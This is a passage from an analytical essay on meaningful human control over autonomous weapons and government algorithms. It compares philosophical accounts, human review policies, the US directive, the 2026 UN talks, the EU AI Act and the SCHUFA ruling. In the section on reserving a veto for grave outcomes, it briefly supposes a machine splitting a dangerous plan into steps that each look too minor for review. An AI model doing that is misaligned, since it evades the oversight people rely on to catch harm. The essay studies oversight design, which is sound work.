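Horowitz and Scharre reply that hardly any weapon has ever met this standard. Nobody can call back a rock after throwing it, and soldiers have fired at targets they couldn't fully see since at least the invention of the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at a distant aircraft relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is clearly in control.

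They contrast the pilot with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it but has no meaningful control. The pilot uses what the sensors show to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate.

Their own standard has three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The military must design and test the weapon, and train its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

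This standard doesn't require a veto over each target. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre argue that people control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on and supervising them. Article 36's 2013 paper, by contrast, required a positive human action to start an attack, so a system that fires unless somebody objects would not meet its standard.

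Horowitz and Scharre are right that a definition of meaningful human control should fit weapons that most people already accept. But long use doesn't prove that people control a weapon well. They write that these defensive systems have operated for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness. Yet a footnote in the same paper gives the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of an accountability gap, in which nobody is responsible for a machine's mistake.

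### Reasons and understanding

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for a deeper explanation of what makes control meaningful. They started from work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail the first condition, because they can see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it.

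Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two conditions for a system that combines people and machines. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. For instance, if children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and change its behavior.

A good record doesn't establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs and classified new pictures correctly. It relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different, so a reviewer who has never refused anything can still help a system meet the condition.

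The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That person needn't be present at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Meaningful control requires the same person to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody has meaningful control, even though the necessary knowledge exists and nobody intends harm.

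A reviewer can also meet one condition without the other. One who decides each proposal by tossing a coin fails the tracking condition, but may understand that the method is random and that others will blame the reviewer for the outcome, which would satisfy tracing.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

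- The system has an explicit moral domain, which sets out where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use for it.
- The people and the machine represent the situation in ways that are appropriate and compatible.
- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between the machine's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

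One of their examples is a hiring program that scores video interviews by analysing facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark and receives a list of candidates who reached it, with no explanation of the scores. The employer could turn down any candidate on the list, but could not tell whether the program had rejected a good candidate because of an accent.

### Two officers with the same veto

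Suppose a machine proposes air strikes, an officer must approve each one, and a refusal cancels the strike. One officer has ten minutes to decide, live video from a separate aircraft, and a report on who lives nearby. She has learned what mistakes the machine tends to make. She knows she will have to explain her decision, and nobody will punish her for refusing.

Another officer has the same formal veto, but he has 20 seconds to decide and a screen showing a location, the word "hostile" and a confidence score. He doesn't know how the machine calculates the score, and his commander expects him to approve.

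| Condition | Informed officer | Nominal officer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and well-tested weapon | Depends on the weapon | Depends on the weapon |
| Informed, conscious decision | Yes | No |
| Enough information to judge lawfulness | Yes | No |
| Timely intervention | Yes, before launch | Only in form |
| Accountability | Yes | He can take the blame, but couldn't have judged better |
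| Tracking | Yes, for reasons against the strike | No, unless the machine does it without him |
| Tracing | Yes | Only through somebody else |
| Explicit moral domain | Depends on the designers | Depends on the designers |
| Compatible representations | Yes, if she and the machine use "hostile" in the same sense | No |
| Responsibility that matches ability and authority | Yes | No |
| Links to people aware of their responsibility | Yes | Weak |

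Even the informed officer doesn't meet every condition by herself. Her veto can't make an unreliable weapon reliable or set the limits within which it should operate. She can refuse a strike, but she can't choose to wait an hour or use a smaller bomb unless the machine proposes it. Her veto therefore makes the system track reasons against a proposal but not reasons for an alternative.

The weapon may still be under meaningful human control even though the nominal officer adds almost nothing. A commander who understood the weapon might have restricted it to a stretch of sea where only warships could be targets. The system could then satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, with or without the officer, by tracking the commander's reasons and tracing back to the commander's understanding.

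The accounts disagree most about when a human must exercise control. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, say that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time to the attack, but they doubt that today's commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough for planning alone to provide it.

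The accounts also differ on whether several people can share the understanding. Horowitz and Scharre allow one person to choose a target and another to release the weapon, with each responsible for their own part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want at least one person who both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. The difference matters in cases like that of the Gettysburg, where several people had useful information but the captain decided without some of it.

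The accounts also disagree on whether control has to be lawful. Horowitz and Scharre require enough information to ensure that an attack is legal. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control, which is why the commander is guilty. Control in their sense is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good.

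### Blame without control

Douer and Meyer call human-in-the-loop policies misleading because people often score low on their measure of responsibility. They expect those scores to fall further as machines improve. In their view, a person contributes much only if they have independent information or choose actions better than the machine does.

They think governments will have to choose between letting machines act alone and limiting their autonomy. They predict that a compromise that keeps a person beside an increasingly capable machine would mostly serve to satisfy regulations. The person might even make the results worse, for instance by reacting too slowly.

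This argument is strong against the nominal officer, who has no independent information, but weaker against the informed officer. If she refuses one strike in 1,000, her average share of the decisions is tiny, but that refusal may prevent a massacre, a benefit the score does not measure. Douer and Meyer's explanation of when people contribute also supports giving reviewers independent evidence, which is close to what Article 36 asks for.

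Douer and Meyer warn that a person can become a "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator for an accident similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how the automation had shaped the situation they faced.

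The nominal officer fits Elish's description. If a strike kills a family, he will be on record as having approved it, although he could not have known the family was there. Douer and Meyer add that falsely calling such people responsible exposes them to legal liability and self-blame.

Roff and Moyes say accountability helps because people who expect consequences have a reason to be careful. But the threat of consequences improves a decision only if more care would have changed it. Threatening the nominal officer with prison wouldn't help him see who was in the building. It might make him veto every proposal, and it would give his superiors less reason to fix the display.

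Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator. Someone who had good evidence and enough time to review it, but approved a strike without looking, is at fault. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property is a reasonable test because it compares the blame a person would bear with their ability and authority to prevent the harm.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Civilian governments have relied heavily on human review too. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, including a White House framework and new state legislation.

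*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies and finds that they assume people can do the oversight asked of them, whereas the evidence suggests they can't. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability when the algorithms cause harm.

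Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

In effect, this gives the public a veto over the whole system before it makes any proposals. The public would judge one system instead of thousands of separate cases, and could take months to decide. But the public would have to rely on forecasts of the system's behavior, and couldn't stop a particular bad decision later.

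Green's criticism applies most strongly to untested vetoes. An agency that planted bad cases and found that its reviewers caught 95 percent of them would have some of the evidence he asks for. But an agency shouldn't assume its reviewers would do that well, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) shares some of Green's concern. Its report on automated decision-making, which also covers systems that follow fixed rules and use no AI, has a section on flawed assumptions about human oversight.

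### A veto for the gravest outcomes

A defender of vetoes can accept most of these criticisms and reply that they apply mainly to people who have to review every proposal. If careful attention is scarce, it should go to the proposals that could do the most harm.

Suppose that in the running example an automatic screen flags 1 percent of proposals as potentially grave, and that these include 90 percent of the disasters. The reviewer then sees only 10 of every 1,000 proposals, and about 9 percent of those are disasters, compared with 0.1 percent of all proposals. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the disasters among them and refuses 5 percent of the good proposals, the screen and reviewer together stop 81 percent of all disasters. The average result is 3.1 units per proposal before counting the reviewer's time.

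A reviewer with the same error rates who checked everything would achieve 3.7 units. But if a careful review takes reviewer time worth 1 unit, checking everything yields a net 2.7 units, while checking only the selected proposals still yields almost 3.1. The comparison probably overstates how well the reviewer who checks everything would do, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

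Some of the literature on weapons supports this defence. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the law and ethics of war reserve certain roles for people. One is the "fail-safe actor", who helps prevent a malfunctioning weapon from causing unlawful harm. A well-informed veto suits this role because the person only has to recognise that something has gone badly wrong and stop it.

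Amoroso and Tamburrini also want people to be accountable and to exercise moral agency in decisions about life and death. A veto reserved for disasters does much less for these aims, since the machine would decide every case the screen let through. Someone who thinks it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies won't be satisfied by a person who steps in once in 1,000 cases.

The defence also depends on the screen. The reviewer never sees the 10 percent of disasters that the screen misses, and whoever designs it decides what counts as grave. A machine could also split a dangerous plan into steps that each look too minor for review. If people can keep only one part of control, a veto over the gravest outcomes is a good candidate, but somebody still has to set the screen's limits and check what gets through.

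### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Both versions require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines a single level for every weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre list requirements in the 2012 version of the directive that would help operators understand their weapons, such as realistic testing, training and displays that make the system's operation clear. The directive also required clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Douer and Meyer describe the policy as limiting supervised autonomous weapons to local defence and fully autonomous ones to non-lethal force. Their reading is slightly too strict, because the directive lets senior officials approve weapons outside those categories.

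The directive therefore requires understanding and some power to stop the system, but not a veto over each target. An operator may exercise "appropriate" judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon.

### The UN talks in November 2026

Existing law requires more than a bare veto. The advocacy group Article 36 points to a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target and must cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. Meeting these duties takes both understanding and the power to stop an attack, although the treaty wasn't written with autonomous weapons in mind.

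Countries have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

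The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a new rule. In Coleman's terms, each has full power to prevent action but almost no power to initiate it.

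The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

The conference set no standard of human control, so its outcome requires neither a veto nor understanding. Much will depend on how the experts define the weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes them as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. If the final instrument used that definition alone, a government could exempt a weapon from the rules by giving an officer 20 seconds and an "approve" button. To prevent this, the instrument would have to specify what the officer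 must understand.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover military systems, but Article 14 sets rules for civilian AI the act classes as high-risk, such as systems for hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

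Article 14 therefore requires both understanding and a veto. It also requires the power to override, which goes further than a veto because a person overseeing a hiring program can invite a candidate the program rejected. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule requires approval, whereas a veto would let action go ahead unless someone objected. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though mistakes there can be especially serious.

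Article 14's main weakness is that it requires a system to make good oversight possible but doesn't guarantee that good oversight will happen. A company could provide training, a clear display and a stop button, and still give each reviewer 400 cases a day. The rules also haven't taken effect. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

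### When a score is already the decision

In a December 2023 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice looked at what happens in practice. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision.

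The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If the rule applied only to the lender's final step, the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the lender might not be able to.

The lender's staff had formal authority over the loan, but the ruling depended on who had real influence over the result. It doesn't require that the reviewer have a veto, and it sets no standard for what the reviewer must understand. It mainly stops companies from avoiding the rules by placing a person between the score and the customer. When the law allows an automated decision because a contract requires it or the customer has agreed, the customer can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human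 to intervene.

The court didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that a loan officer relies on it too much, since a careful officer would also usually agree with an accurate score. A regulator would need to find out what the officer does when the score is wrong.
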